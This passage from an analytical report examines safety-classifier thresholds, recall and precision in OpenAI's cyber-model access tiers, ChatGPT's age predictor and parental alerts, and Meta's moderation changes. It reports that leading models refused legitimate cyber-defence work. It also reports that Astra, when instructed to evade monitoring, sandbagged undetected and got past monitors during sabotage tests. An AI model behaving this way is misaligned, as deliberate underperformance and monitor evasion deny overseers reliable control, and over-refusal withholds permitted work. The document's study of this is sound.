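Between these launches, in May 2026, OpenAI began a limited preview of another specialised model, announced in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). Daybreak's two tiers followed in August. Axios reported in *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) that many defenders had been encountering high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI conceded in *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* that its safeguards can block legitimate defensive work. It added that even without them, Sol still refuses some requests, such as testing systems in live use, so OpenAI trained a separate model. Changing a classifier's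 threshold cannot fix refusals that come from the model's own training.

Daybreak Blue removes the system-level safeguards, which goes further than raising a threshold. If an attacker gets into the programme, those safeguards have zero recall on that person's requests. The Next Web lists the remaining controls as identity verification, account security, monitoring, limits on approved uses and legal attestations. OpenAI does not expect vetting to work every time, and listed attackers who gain trusted access among the remaining risks of GPT-5.3-Codex. A launch specification that relies on vetting should include its error rates.

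OpenAI has also varied strictness based on what it knows about a user. For GPT-5, it could withhold an answer from a flagged user until the monitor had finished checking it. For other users, the monitor might run while the model wrote and interrupt if necessary. Flagged users wait longer for answers, but they don't see harmful text before the monitor reacts.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

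In August 2026, OpenAI delayed Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. Within days, it released GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it had rated High, to vetted defenders. The Next Web argued that the decisions were consistent because the framework governs what a model can do, not who may use it. On that reading, a less capable model with fewer restrictions could launch while a more capable one with more restrictions waited.

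OpenAI released Astra in September with the Critical rating. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) explains that a model with this rating can, given the right tools and access, find unknown vulnerabilities and exploit them across several well-protected systems without a person directing each step. According to Mathrubhumi, an Indian news outlet, OpenAI offered a less restricted version to vetted defenders, infrastructure maintainers and security researchers through Daybreak. People have to qualify for that version first, whereas any logged-in user of GPT-5.3-Codex started with access to high-risk dual-use help and could lose it through suspicious behaviour.

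The rating also changed OpenAI's rules for its own staff. When it launched GPT-5.3-Codex, the company wrote that its framework was ambiguous about models used only internally. It said it had meant to require safeguards for such models only if they combined High cyber ability with the ability to work autonomously for long periods, and admitted that it had no robust test for that autonomy. For Astra, OpenAI accepted that the framework required safeguards for internal use too. It encrypted stored copies of the model, monitored every internal use that involved tools, and paused work that did not comply. Astra also had to pass alignment tests before staff could use it widely.

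For the public release, OpenAI also added a monitor that looks for misaligned behaviour by Astra whenever the model uses tools. It may be less reliable than the monitors for users' requests. In tests where OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform without being detected and sometimes got past the internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. Astra was also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. A monitor's recall on an earlier model's reasoning could therefore overstate how much it would catch with Astra, even at the same threshold.

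## OpenAI's age predictor, the shelved adult mode and alerts to parents

OpenAI's biology and cyber monitors judge what a user is asking for, while its age predictor estimates whether the user is a minor. The predictor's recall is the share of minors it recognises, and its false positives are adults it takes for minors. Since January 2026 OpenAI has used it to decide which ChatGPT accounts get extra protections. According to news reports, it was also meant to keep minors out of an erotic "adult mode", which the company postponed and then shelved.

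### How ChatGPT estimates a user's age

The predictor uses behaviour and account details. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is active, and usage patterns over time. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds the general topics a user talks about. Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube’s* classifies this as age inference, as distinct from methods that estimate age from a face or an email address.

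If the predictor estimates that an account probably belongs to someone under 18, ChatGPT limits graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, sexual or violent role play, and content that promotes extreme dieting. The estimate can change as the account's history grows, so an adult who gave a correct date of birth and has used the ordinary version for months may be switched to the restricted one and get an email explaining how to prove their age.

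ChatGPT also applies the restrictions when OpenAI isn't confident about a user's age or has too little information. This can be sensible under the formula used earlier for the hypothetical service. Suppose that treating a minor as an adult is ten times as bad as treating an adult as a minor. ChatGPT should then restrict any user who is at least 9% likely to be under 18. If wrongly restricted adults can easily undo the mistake, and this makes it one-fifth as bad on average, the threshold falls to about 2%.

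### Why one error is easier to correct than the other

A restricted adult can prove their age through Persona, an identity-verification company, with a live selfie or a government ID, depending on the country. In Italy, Persona may ask for both. Once Persona confirms the user is an adult, ChatGPT removes the restrictions and OpenAI stops running the predictor on that account. OpenAI says that it never receives the selfie or the ID, and that Persona deletes them within seven days.

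This remedy is still a burden for some people. After the January rollout, TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that adults, including paying subscribers, were getting stuck in the teen version, and quoted one who would cancel rather than send a selfie. According to TechRadar, Persona then told OpenAI only whether the user was an adult. OpenAI now says it receives a date of birth or an estimated age. Verification isn't available on every account, although OpenAI promised in January that wrongly restricted users would "always" have a fast and simple way to restore their access. Adults who can't or won't verify stay restricted, so the average harm from a false positive can fall by four-fifths only if at least four in five wrongly restricted adults verify.

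A minor whom ChatGPT treats as an adult gets no such email and has little reason to complain. OpenAI therefore learns from appeals only about adults it wrongly restricted. Suppose the predictor restricts 1 million accounts and 200,000 of their owners prove they are adults. Its precision is then at most 80%, and could be much lower, because the other 800,000 may include adults who didn't verify.

This can bias later versions of the classifier. OpenAI says that running the predictor helps it learn which signals improve accuracy. If OpenAI learned mainly from adults' appeals, nearly every correction would push the classifier towards restricting fewer people, and recall could fall without anyone noticing. OpenAI also shows no ads to accounts it treats as under 18, so it loses revenue on false positives, while a missed minor may still see ads.

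The verification step can also make errors, for example if an older sibling takes the selfie. OpenAI stops predicting age after a successful check, so the predictor can't correct the mistake later. If the predictor recognised 90% of minors and 5% of those then passed verification, 14.5% of minors would end up in the adult version instead of 10%. The developer therefore needs a target for the two steps together, because a target for the predictor alone would not include verification errors.

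### Adult mode and the 12% figure

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would create erotica for verified adults from December, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache*. OpenAI told Fortune (2025) that it was building an age predictor. Users of uncertain age would get the under-18 version, and adults could prove their age to unlock more.

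The launch slipped to the first quarter of 2026. On 6 March, OpenAI confirmed another delay, the second according to QOSHE's *OpenAI’s delayed ‘adult mode’ underscores the challenges of age-gating AI* (2026). Later that month, the Financial Times reported that the company had put the project on hold indefinitely, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reports that the project still had no launch date in September 2026.

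Between the March delay and the indefinite hold, the Wall Street Journal reported that the predictor had at one point classified about 12% of minors as adults. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* repeats that figure and the Journal's estimate that about 100 million people under 18 used ChatGPT every week. At that rate, ChatGPT would have treated about 12 million minors a week as adults.

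That number depends on two assumptions, the first being that the 12% applies to all minors. Minors who state their age truthfully get the restrictions automatically, so ChatGPT doesn't need to predict their age. If half of the 100 million did that and the predictor missed 12% of the rest, the number would be 6 million.

The second assumption is that adult mode would have been open to anyone the predictor classed as an adult, without a further check. Reports on the Journal's article suggest this, and NDTV called the predictor one of the most significant hurdles for the launch. But Altman had promised erotica to verified adults, and The Decoder noted that ChatGPT's app code referred to planned age verification. If every user had needed to pass a selfie or ID check, the relevant number would have been how many minors could get past it.

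A 12% miss rate is a recall of 88%, but the reports don't mention how many adults the predictor was restricting at the same threshold. They also don't make clear whether the 12% came from a test set or real accounts, or how much the predictor had improved since.

OpenAI told the Journal that the predictor performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be completely foolproof. Both statements may be true, but a miss rate that matches other companies' age checks may still be too high for erotica. OpenAI's January announcement and its help page give no accuracy figures, and no launch criterion for adult mode appears to be public. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI had set a target for the miss rate or whether 12% failed to meet it. If OpenAI had decided to tolerate missing 1 million minors a week, for example, the predictor would have needed a recall of 99%.

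The delay had other causes too. OpenAI briefed its council of outside advisers on wellbeing in January, and all eight members objected, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. They expected minors to get around the protections and also feared that erotica would make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT. Employees worried about compulsive use and about chats becoming more extreme. The company was also struggling to allow erotica while reliably blocking scenarios involving child abuse or a lack of consent, which is a separate classification problem with its own misses.

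OpenAI attributed the March delay to other work that mattered to more users. The Financial Times reported that investors thought the rewards too small for the risk, and that OpenAI wanted to wait for long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment. Even a predictor with no errors would not have resolved most of these objections, much as a higher threshold would not have resolved most objections to Apple's photo scanning. The 12% miss rate may well have contributed to the decision, but the reports don't support calling it the sole cause.

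### One predictor, two standards

OpenAI introduced the same predictor for teen protections on 20 January 2026, in the month that its advisers objected to adult mode. Even if the predictor still missed 12% of minors then, using it for one purpose and delaying the other could have been consistent, because the errors have different consequences:

| | Teen protections | Adult mode |
|---|---|---|
| A minor classed as an adult | Keeps the version they would have had anyway | Gains access to erotic chats |
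| An adult classed as a minor | Loses content they could already use | Has to verify before using a new option |
| The alternative | Rely on the age that users state | Don't launch, or verify everyone |

Before the predictor, a 14-year-old who claimed to be 20 got ChatGPT without the protections for minors. A predictor with 88% recall extends those protections to 88% of such users, and even 50% recall would help. Adult mode would have given minors access to something new, so every minor the predictor missed would have added harm that OpenAI could avoid by not launching it.

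OpenAI could in principle use one classifier for both purposes by setting two thresholds. It might restrict an account if the user is at least 30% likely to be under 18, and open adult mode without further checks only if that chance is below 1%. Everyone in between would keep the ordinary version of ChatGPT but would have to verify their age to access erotica. At the 1% threshold, the predictor might miss 2% of minors instead of 12%. It is hard to guess how many more adults would have to verify their age, since a 19-year-old student may use ChatGPT much as a 17-year-old does.

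The complaints from adults in January don't show that the predictor was inaccurate, because with so many users even a low false-positive rate could produce many complaints. ChatGPT had over 1 billion weekly users by September 2026, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. If about 900 million of them were adults, a false-positive rate of 0.1% would restrict 900,000 adults.

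Measuring the misses would be easier here than for most safety classifiers. On the same figures, with 12 million minors classed as adults, about one in 76 adult-classed accounts would belong to a minor. If OpenAI asked the owners of 10,000 random adult-classed accounts for proof of age, it could expect about 130 of them to be minors. A search through 10,000 unflagged requests at the hypothetical service would probably find no harmful ones. But asking for proof of age would be intrusive, and minors would be the most likely to refuse. OpenAI could instead take teenagers who stated their age truthfully, hide that age from the predictor, and count how many it classed as minors, though teenagers who lie about their age may use ChatGPT differently.

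### ChatGPT for Teens

In August 2026 OpenAI began to rely more on the predictor when it launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of restrictions, study features and parental controls for users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says that users are placed in it automatically if they state an age in that range or the predictor estimates that they are under 18. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens*, quotes Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, as saying that teenagers would not need to change anything.

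The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, tested whether OpenAI's age predictor worked for teenagers who had registered as adults. Its testers sent roughly 1,000 prompts from adult accounts over a week (Fowler, 2026, *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*). They wrote about puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and eventually said repeatedly that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its answers, but no account switched to the teen version.

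The predictor classifies accounts, so the sample size is the number of accounts tested, which is much smaller than the thousand prompts. If the testers had used ten accounts, and those were independent and typical of teenagers who lie about their age, the result would support a recall below about 26% within the first week. But adult testers may not have used ChatGPT at the hours or in the patterns that the predictor associates with teenagers, and the predictor may need more than a week of history. Recall could therefore be much higher for accounts with a longer history.

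It's harder to explain why a user who repeatedly says she is 13 stays in the adult version. Some adults write such things in fiction or while helping a child, so a single statement shouldn't be treated as proof of age. But OpenAI's stated rule is to restrict accounts when it isn't confident of the user's age, and repeated statements should at least have created doubt. The predictor may have given more weight to the adult age stated at registration, or may not yet have taken the chats into account.

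### What prevalence implies for alerts to parents

OpenAI also uses classifiers to decide when to warn a parent that a teenager may be in danger. It introduced parental controls in September 2025. According to Fortune (2026), the parent and teenager must both agree to link their accounts, and the parent then gets safety notifications in a limited set of high-risk situations, such as a risk of self-harm. OpenAI added notifications about eating disorders in August 2026. The monitor has two stages, and OpenAI's employees are the second. They review everything the system flags before a parent is notified, and the company aims to notify parents within an hour of the prompt, as Jonas told Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*.

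OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that, at such low prevalence, useful recall requires accepting some false positives.

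The figures cover users of all ages, and teenagers may differ. But suppose that 0.15% applied to 1 million teenagers with linked accounts, and that a classifier flagged 95% of those at risk and 1% of the others each week. Suppose also that reviewers passed on 95% of the correct flags and 5% of the false ones:

| In one week | Teenagers at risk | Other teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| Linked accounts | 1,500 | 998,500 |
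| Flagged by the classifier | 1,425 | 9,985 |
| Parents alerted after review | 1,354 | 499 |

Without reviewers, seven of every eight alerts would be false. Review raises precision from 12% to 73%, but it also raises the number of at-risk teenagers who go without an alert from 75 to 146. The reviewers would have to read about 11,400 flags a week, which averages 68 an hour, with probably far more in the evening. If the classifier scored single messages, of which 0.05% are concerning, its precision before review would be under 5% at the same error rates. For half of its message flags to be correct, its false-positive rate would have to be below 0.05%.

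The prevalence estimate is uncertain. OpenAI warned that such conversations are hard to detect and that small differences in measurement could change the figures considerably. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of users and OpenAI did not correct for those errors, they would account for two-thirds of a measured 0.15%. True prevalence would then be about 0.05%, and the classifier's precision in the example would fall from 12% to under 5%.

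A wrongly restricted adult can regain access by verifying their age, but OpenAI can't undo an alert that a parent has read. A false alert might frighten a family or expose something a teenager had good reason to keep private, and teenagers who expect false alerts might move to an account that isn't linked. Missing a real crisis can lead to a death, and it can also lead to lawsuits. The attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026).

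Because both errors are so serious, a launch criterion for alerts would need a minimum recall and a minimum precision, each measured after human review. The one-hour aim is a useful third requirement, but it can't replace the other two. If OpenAI measures the delay only for alerts it sends, the measurement will leave out conversations that the classifier never flags.

### No alerts on new accounts

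The Youth AI Safety Institute published its assessment of ChatGPT for Teens on 7 October 2026. Its testers sent more than 4,000 prompts, some before the August launch and some after. In one part of the study, they posed as teenagers on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents and wrote explicitly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. These conversations lasted 15 minutes to an hour, and none of the parent accounts received an alert. The testers received four alerts elsewhere in the study, all on accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive subjects.

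This result would support a recall below about 22% if the dozen accounts were independent and typical, but they were all new, and a single fault could have stopped alerts on every one. The test is strong evidence that something failed for new accounts and much weaker evidence about established ones. Outsiders can't tell whether the classifier failed to flag the conversations, the reviewers dismissed them, or the alerts never went out. The institute did not report how often parents get alerts about harmless conversations, so the study doesn't measure the false-positive rate either.

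OpenAI disputed the findings. It told Engadget that the system may need a few hours after accounts are linked before it can send alerts, and that a technical issue may also have caused delays. Yeni Şafak's *Study warns ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children* reports OpenAI's view that much of the testing may have happened before the parental controls were fully active. The institute replied that it had confirmed with OpenAI before testing that the teen features had fully launched. Fowler adds that OpenAI disclosed the activation delay only after the tests, and that the testers also saw failures long after that delay had passed. The institute receives funding from industry, including the OpenAI Foundation, and says it has full editorial independence.

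A delay of a few hours would explain some of the missing alerts, but it's also a weakness in the product. Some parents link accounts because they are already worried, and they may need an alert most on the first evening. A recall figure measured only on active accounts would leave out those hours.

A fairly small retest could settle much of this dispute. If testers waited a day after linking each account and found three missed alerts in 12 independent accounts, they could reject a recall of 95%, because a system with that recall would miss three or more only about 2% of the time.

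The institute inferred that alerts depend more on an account's accumulated history than on how serious a message is. OpenAI has not confirmed this, but a developer might choose such a design to avoid false alerts. In the example above, one flag raises the chance that a teenager is at risk from 0.15% to about 12%, and a second flag would raise it to 93% if its errors were independent of the first. Requiring two flags would reduce recall only from 95% to 90% for teenagers who raise the subject twice, but to zero for those who raise it once. Apple's threshold of 30 matches likewise missed people who stored only a few abuse images. A better rule might alert parents after one very serious message or several milder ones, with a separate recall target for each.

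In 2026 OpenAI described risk that becomes clear only over time as a difficult, long-term challenge for its models. The tests with new accounts instead covered risk that was clear within a single conversation, in which one tester wrote that she needed to make a plan to end it.

### Crisis advice and the 95% threshold

ChatGPT's own answer also matters because most teenagers have no linked parent account to receive an alert, or may have one that isn't active yet. The institute wrote 390 mental health prompts, and three child psychiatrists judged that 201 of them needed a crisis response. ChatGPT named a hotline in 33% of its answers to those 201 prompts before the August launch and in 23% afterwards. Referrals to a specific medical or mental health professional fell from 68% to 58%, but ChatGPT encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult more often.

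The institute applies a threshold of 95% to the five most severe harms it tests, and ChatGPT for Teens fell below it on three. OpenAI's own figures from October 2025 look better, with an earlier model scoring 91% on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. But OpenAI was measuring compliance with its own definition of a good answer, so an answer that urges a teenager to tell her mother and gives no hotline number might pass one test and fail the other.

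Experts don't fully agree on what a good answer is either. Clinicians who rated OpenAI's models' answers in such conversations, at the company's request, agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. A 95% threshold for these answers therefore needs a written rule for what counts as a failure, because two qualified reviewers could otherwise disagree on whether the same model meets it.

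## Meta's higher confidence thresholds and what happened afterwards

In January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company would tune its filters to require "much higher confidence before taking down content", so that they would remove fewer harmless posts. According to Truth on the Market (2025), he called this a trade-off because the filters would also catch less harmful content. Companies rarely admit so openly that they are lowering recall. Meta has since published figures on wrongful removals and on the harmful content that remained, so outsiders can at least partly follow the results.

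### What Meta changed

Meta raised its confidence thresholds mainly because of the number of mistakes it was making. According to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta removed millions of items a day in December 2024 and estimated that one or two in every ten of these removals might have been wrong. That estimate, which excludes action against large spam attacks, corresponds to a precision of 80% to 90%.

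Besides raising thresholds, Meta required several layers of review before some removals. It took systems that made too many mistakes offline while it worked on them, and gave other classifiers additional signals. Of these changes, only the additional signals could reduce wrongful removals without causing more missed violations.

Meta kept searching proactively for illegal content and severe violations, including drug dealing and child sexual exploitation. For less severe violations, it began to rely more on users' reports, but it still hid bullying and some other harmful content from teenagers without waiting for a report.

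Different thresholds for different harms make sense under the cost formula used earlier for the hypothetical service. Meta did not publish its thresholds, but suppose it had removed posts that were at least 60% likely to be bullying and then raised that to 90%. The change would mean treating a wrongful removal as nine times as bad as a miss, up from 1.5 times. For child exploitation, where a miss does far more damage, a much lower threshold can be right.

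Critics objected before any results were available. The Center for Countering Digital Hate warned in *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025) that enforcement could stop in 97% of key areas, including hate speech and bullying. The digital-rights group EFF welcomed Meta's recognition that automated moderation made mistakes, but was concerned about the hateful conduct rules Meta had revised at the same time.

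### Fewer mistakes and far fewer removals

Meta reported that it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025. In August, its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75% on a weekly basis. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the first worldwide figures, with precision above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. By the end of June 2026, precision was around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

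Meta's mistakes could have fallen because it removed less content, even if its classifiers became no more accurate. A company that removes 100 posts, 15 of them wrongly, and then removes only 50 with the same precision halves its mistakes. Between the first quarters of 2024 and 2025, Meta's removals of hateful content fell from 7.4 million to 3.4 million and its action on bullying fell from 7.9 million items to 5.1 million, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. EMARKETER gives the hateful-content totals for Facebook and Instagram together, but Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* attributes the 3.4 million to Facebook alone and reports that it was the lowest figure since 2018.

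Social Media Today made the same objection in December 2025, arguing that fewer removals naturally lead to fewer mistakes. It also noted that proactive detection of bullying had fallen by 20%. Measuring precision partly addresses this objection because precision is a rate, not a count of mistakes, but it usually rises when a company raises its thresholds, even if the classifier is no better.

Meta also stressed that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted in the third quarter of 2025. Nearly all posts are harmless, so this is compatible with one in ten removals being a mistake. The Post Millennial put the total at 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram.

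### Violent content on Facebook roughly tripled

Meta tracks its misses with a measure it also calls prevalence, but its figure is the share of views that show violating content after enforcement. For violent and graphic content on Facebook, it changed as follows:

| Period | Share of views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Last quarter of 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| First quarter of 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and work to reduce mistakes |
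| Second quarter of 2025 | Higher again | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely changes in how reviewers label samples |
| Last quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection technology |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Bullying on Facebook rose much less at first, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08% in the first quarter of 2025, which Meta attributed to a spike in sharing in March. The figure rose again in the third quarter, and Meta attributed that rise largely to labelling. According to Meta's *Bullying and Harassment*, the figure covers only bullying that reviewers can recognise without a deeper understanding of the context, so it leaves out subtler abuse.

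Meta has told its critics that prevalence stayed about the same for most kinds of harm. Some figures improved. Between the end of 2025 and mid-2026, adult nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% of views on Facebook to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta credited to large language models that closed gaps in enforcement.

The strongest evidence that the new thresholds increased misses is Meta's own statement that its efforts to reduce mistakes had raised violent content in the second quarter of 2025. Meta had little reason to say so if it were untrue, and it took further measures to limit the increase. How much of the later rise has the same cause is much less clear. If removed posts get no views, then

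share of views that remain violating = share without enforcement × (1 − recall)

If 1.3% of views would be of violent content without enforcement, and the classifiers have a recall of 95%, then 0.065% of views would still be of violent content. That share would rise to about 0.2% if recall fell to 85%, or if people posted three times as much violent content and recall stayed the same. Readers can't tell from the published figures which of these changes occurred.

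Changes in labelling add to the uncertainty. In 2024, before the new thresholds, better training for the people who label samples raised the measured prevalence of violent content on Facebook, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024). Changes to the rules can lower measured prevalence, because if Meta permits a kind of post that it used to prohibit, the figure falls although people see the same posts. SMEX, a digital-rights organisation, argued that the January changes affected which posts Meta assessed and reported as hate speech, so the stable figures probably did not reflect what was happening on its platforms.

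Outsiders can't relabel Meta's samples to settle these questions. In March 2026 Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that the company was also starting to use AI to measure prevalence. If the AI that labels the samples misses the same harmful posts as the AI that removes content, those posts count as harmless and prevalence appears to fall. The improvement in nudity would be more convincing if human reviewers had labelled the samples from both periods by the same rules.

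### Sampling the traffic that nobody flagged

The simplest way to count misses is to label a random sample of unflagged items, but the sample has to be large when harm is rare. Estimating the harmful share p to within 20% of its value, at 95% confidence, takes a sample with about 96 harmful items, or about 96 / p items in total. That is 48,000 items if 0.2% are harmful and 137,000 if 0.07% are. The hypothetical service's original classifier missed one harmful request per 198,000 unflagged ones, so its developer would have to label about 19 million requests, or two days' traffic.

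Labelling more of the items with high scores reduces the cost. Suppose a social platform has 1 million unflagged posts in a week, 700 of them harmful, though the company doesn't know that number. Its reviewers can label 10,000 posts. The company sorts the posts into three bands by the classifier's score:

| Score band | Posts | Harmful posts | Posts labelled | Harmful posts found on average | Posts each labelled one stands for |
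|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 10,000 | 600 | 3,000 | 180 | 3.3 |
| Middle | 90,000 | 90 | 3,000 | 3 | 30 |
| Low | 900,000 | 10 | 4,000 | 0.04 | 225 |

To estimate the number of harmful posts, the company has to multiply the number found in each band by the number of posts that each labelled one stands for, then add the results. If the reviewers find 180, 3 and none in the three bands, the estimate is 600 + 90 + 0 = 690 harmful posts. Dividing the 183 found by the 10,000 labelled would give a prevalence 26 times too high. The margin of error is about 150 either way, compared with about 520 for a simple random sample of the same size. A simple random sample would need about 100,000 labels to match that precision.

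This also gives the recall in production. If the platform removed 3,200 posts that week and a check shows that 2,800 of them were harmful, recall is 2,800 / (2,800 + 690), or about 80%.

The estimate is least reliable in the low band. Finding no harmful posts among 4,000 is compatible with a rate of up to 0.075%, or about 675 harmful posts among the 900,000. The smaller margin of error is reliable only if the classifier seldom gives harmful posts very low scores, which is what people who try to evade it want. A company can reduce this problem by sorting posts with a second signal, such as user reports or another classifier's score.

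Meta uses a similar method for wrongful removals. *False Positive Volume* explains that the company measures precision separately for parts of the platform, applies each result to the number of removals there, and adds up the errors. A single precision figure for the whole platform would mostly reflect spam, since Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of spam items a quarter. If Meta removed 300 million spam items with 95% precision and 5 million bullying posts with 70% precision, overall precision would be 94.6%, even though 30% of the bullying removals were wrong.

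Labellers also make mistakes, so Meta sometimes has two people review the same item and a third settle disagreements. It publishes its precision as a 95% confidence range. The precision measure covers most of its enforcement actions, but not yet all.

### What appeals reveal

Appeals are a cheaper source of information about false positives, because users pick out the suspected errors themselves. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), which EU law requires, gives figures for the first half of 2025. These are for posts and other content, excluding advertising and Marketplace listings:

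| Reason for removal | Items removed | Appeals as a share of removals | Restored, as a share of appeals | Restored, as a share of removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 14% | 55% | 7.6% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 23% | 17% | 4.0% |
| Hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 21% | 12% | 2.5% |
| Spam | 10.9 million | 4% | 27% | 1.0% |
| All reasons | 23.8 million | 9% | 35% | 3.3% |

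If every unappealed removal was correct, about 3.3% of all removals were wrong. If unappealed removals were wrong as often as appealed ones, the error rate was 35%. The true rate is probably between the two, since people with a good case are more likely to appeal but many do not. Meta estimated a worldwide error rate of just under 10% for Facebook in the following quarter, based on labelled samples.

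Even the lower figure is approximate. Some appeals concern removals from an earlier period, and Meta points out that a post may be restored even if removing it was not an error, and that some errors are never reversed. Differences between languages are also hard to interpret. Facebook later restored 23.1% of the Italian content that its automated systems had acted on, compared with 6.0% of the Romanian content. This may be because the classifiers are worse in Italian or because Italian speakers appeal more often.

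Users of all platforms in the EU have appealed 165 million decisions through the companies' own systems, and the companies reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission. Reversal rates can be much higher at outside bodies, which handle only the disputes that users pursue furthest. Appeals Centre Europe, one such body, ruled against the platform in more than three-quarters of its decisions. But it also ruled for the user when a platform failed to send it the content, according to Tech Buzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*, so some of those rulings do not show that the platform was wrong.

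Appeals can also reveal misses. Appeals Centre Europe accepts disputes about content that a platform has left up (*Transparency Report*, 2026). On Facebook, people who had reported posts and other content made 1.9 million complaints about Meta's decisions in the first half of 2025, and Meta then removed content in about 10% of cases. Those removals corrected real misses, but they include only the ones that somebody saw, reported and then complained about.

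After the January changes, Meta also saw fewer appeals and fewer restored posts. One would expect both to fall when a company removes less content, whether or not its decisions have improved.

### Running silently before acting

Before Meta fully launches a new classifier, it logs what the classifier would have done without acting on any posts, and reviewers check the logged decisions. This method, which Anthropic called a shadow deployment, tests the classifier on current posts instead of the older ones used in training.

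A platform can also check whether a new classifier has better recall than the old one without searching for every post they miss. Suppose the social platform runs a new classifier silently beside the old one for a week. Both flag the same 2,800 posts, the old one flags another 400, and the new one flags a different 300. Reviewers need to label only the 700 posts on which the two disagree. If 200 of the 400 and 240 of the 300 are harmful, the new classifier catches 40 more harmful posts and flags 140 fewer harmless ones.

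Meta uses a comparison of this kind as a launch criterion. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company switches to a newer AI system only after that system has consistently outperformed existing methods in all tests. Meta also requires each model to meet "specific accuracy benchmarks", but does not publish the values. A requirement to beat the existing system is easy to test, but it guarantees little if that system is poor. In one early test, AI caught more than twice as much sexual solicitation as human reviewers. If both examined the same posts, the reviewers must have missed more than half of the solicitation in them.

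In a staged rollout, the classifier first acts on perhaps 1% of traffic, then 10%, then all of it. This lets a developer see how users respond when posts are removed, which silent running can't show, and it limits the damage from a fault. In late 2025 a bug more than doubled Meta's false positives for a very brief period. Facebook had been wrongly removing about 400,000 items a day in the previous quarter, so doubling that rate would add another 400,000 a day. A new classifier with the same fault would add only about 4,000 a day if it ran on 1% of traffic.

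A staged rollout can also show what caused a change in prevalence. Meta could have kept the old thresholds for a random 5% of posts and had the same reviewers label samples from both groups in the same weeks. The difference in prevalence between the groups would then have measured the effect of the new thresholds, since wars, elections and new labelling rules would have affected both groups alike. However, Meta would have wrongly removed more of the posts in the 5% than it would have under the new thresholds.

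### Alarms for drift

A classifier that works at launch can get worse as users and topics change. Meta monitors how many posts each system acts on, how many users appeal and how often those appeals succeed. When these figures look abnormal, engineers may investigate by sending a sample of the classifier's recent decisions to human labellers. If the classifier has clearly broken, they withdraw it instead.

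An alarm needs its own threshold. Suppose users file 1,000 appeals a day against one classifier's decisions and normally win 30% of them. An alarm set to sound when the daily rate exceeds about 34% would go off by chance roughly once every two years. But Meta's EU report lists 14 main reasons for removal and 24 languages, which makes 336 combinations. If each had a separate alarm set the same way, the company would get a false alarm about every two days.

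These alarms are also much better at detecting false positives than misses. If abusive users find wording that the classifier doesn't recognise, it flags fewer posts and fewer people appeal, which looks like an improvement. A sudden fall in removals can still reveal a fault, such as the bug that reduced Facebook's action on organised hate early in 2025. A gradual fall is harder to interpret. Facebook's EU figures for hate speech fell by about 19% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, and those for bullying fell by about 30%. Social Media Today suggested that people in the region might be using Facebook less.

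To detect a gradual loss of recall, a company has to keep labelling unflagged posts, for example by taking a small weekly sample across all three score bands. It can mix in a few hundred previously labelled posts without telling the reviewers which ones they are. If reviewers who used to call half of those posts violent now call 60% violent, their standard has changed, and the company can correct the new prevalence figure before comparing it with earlier ones.

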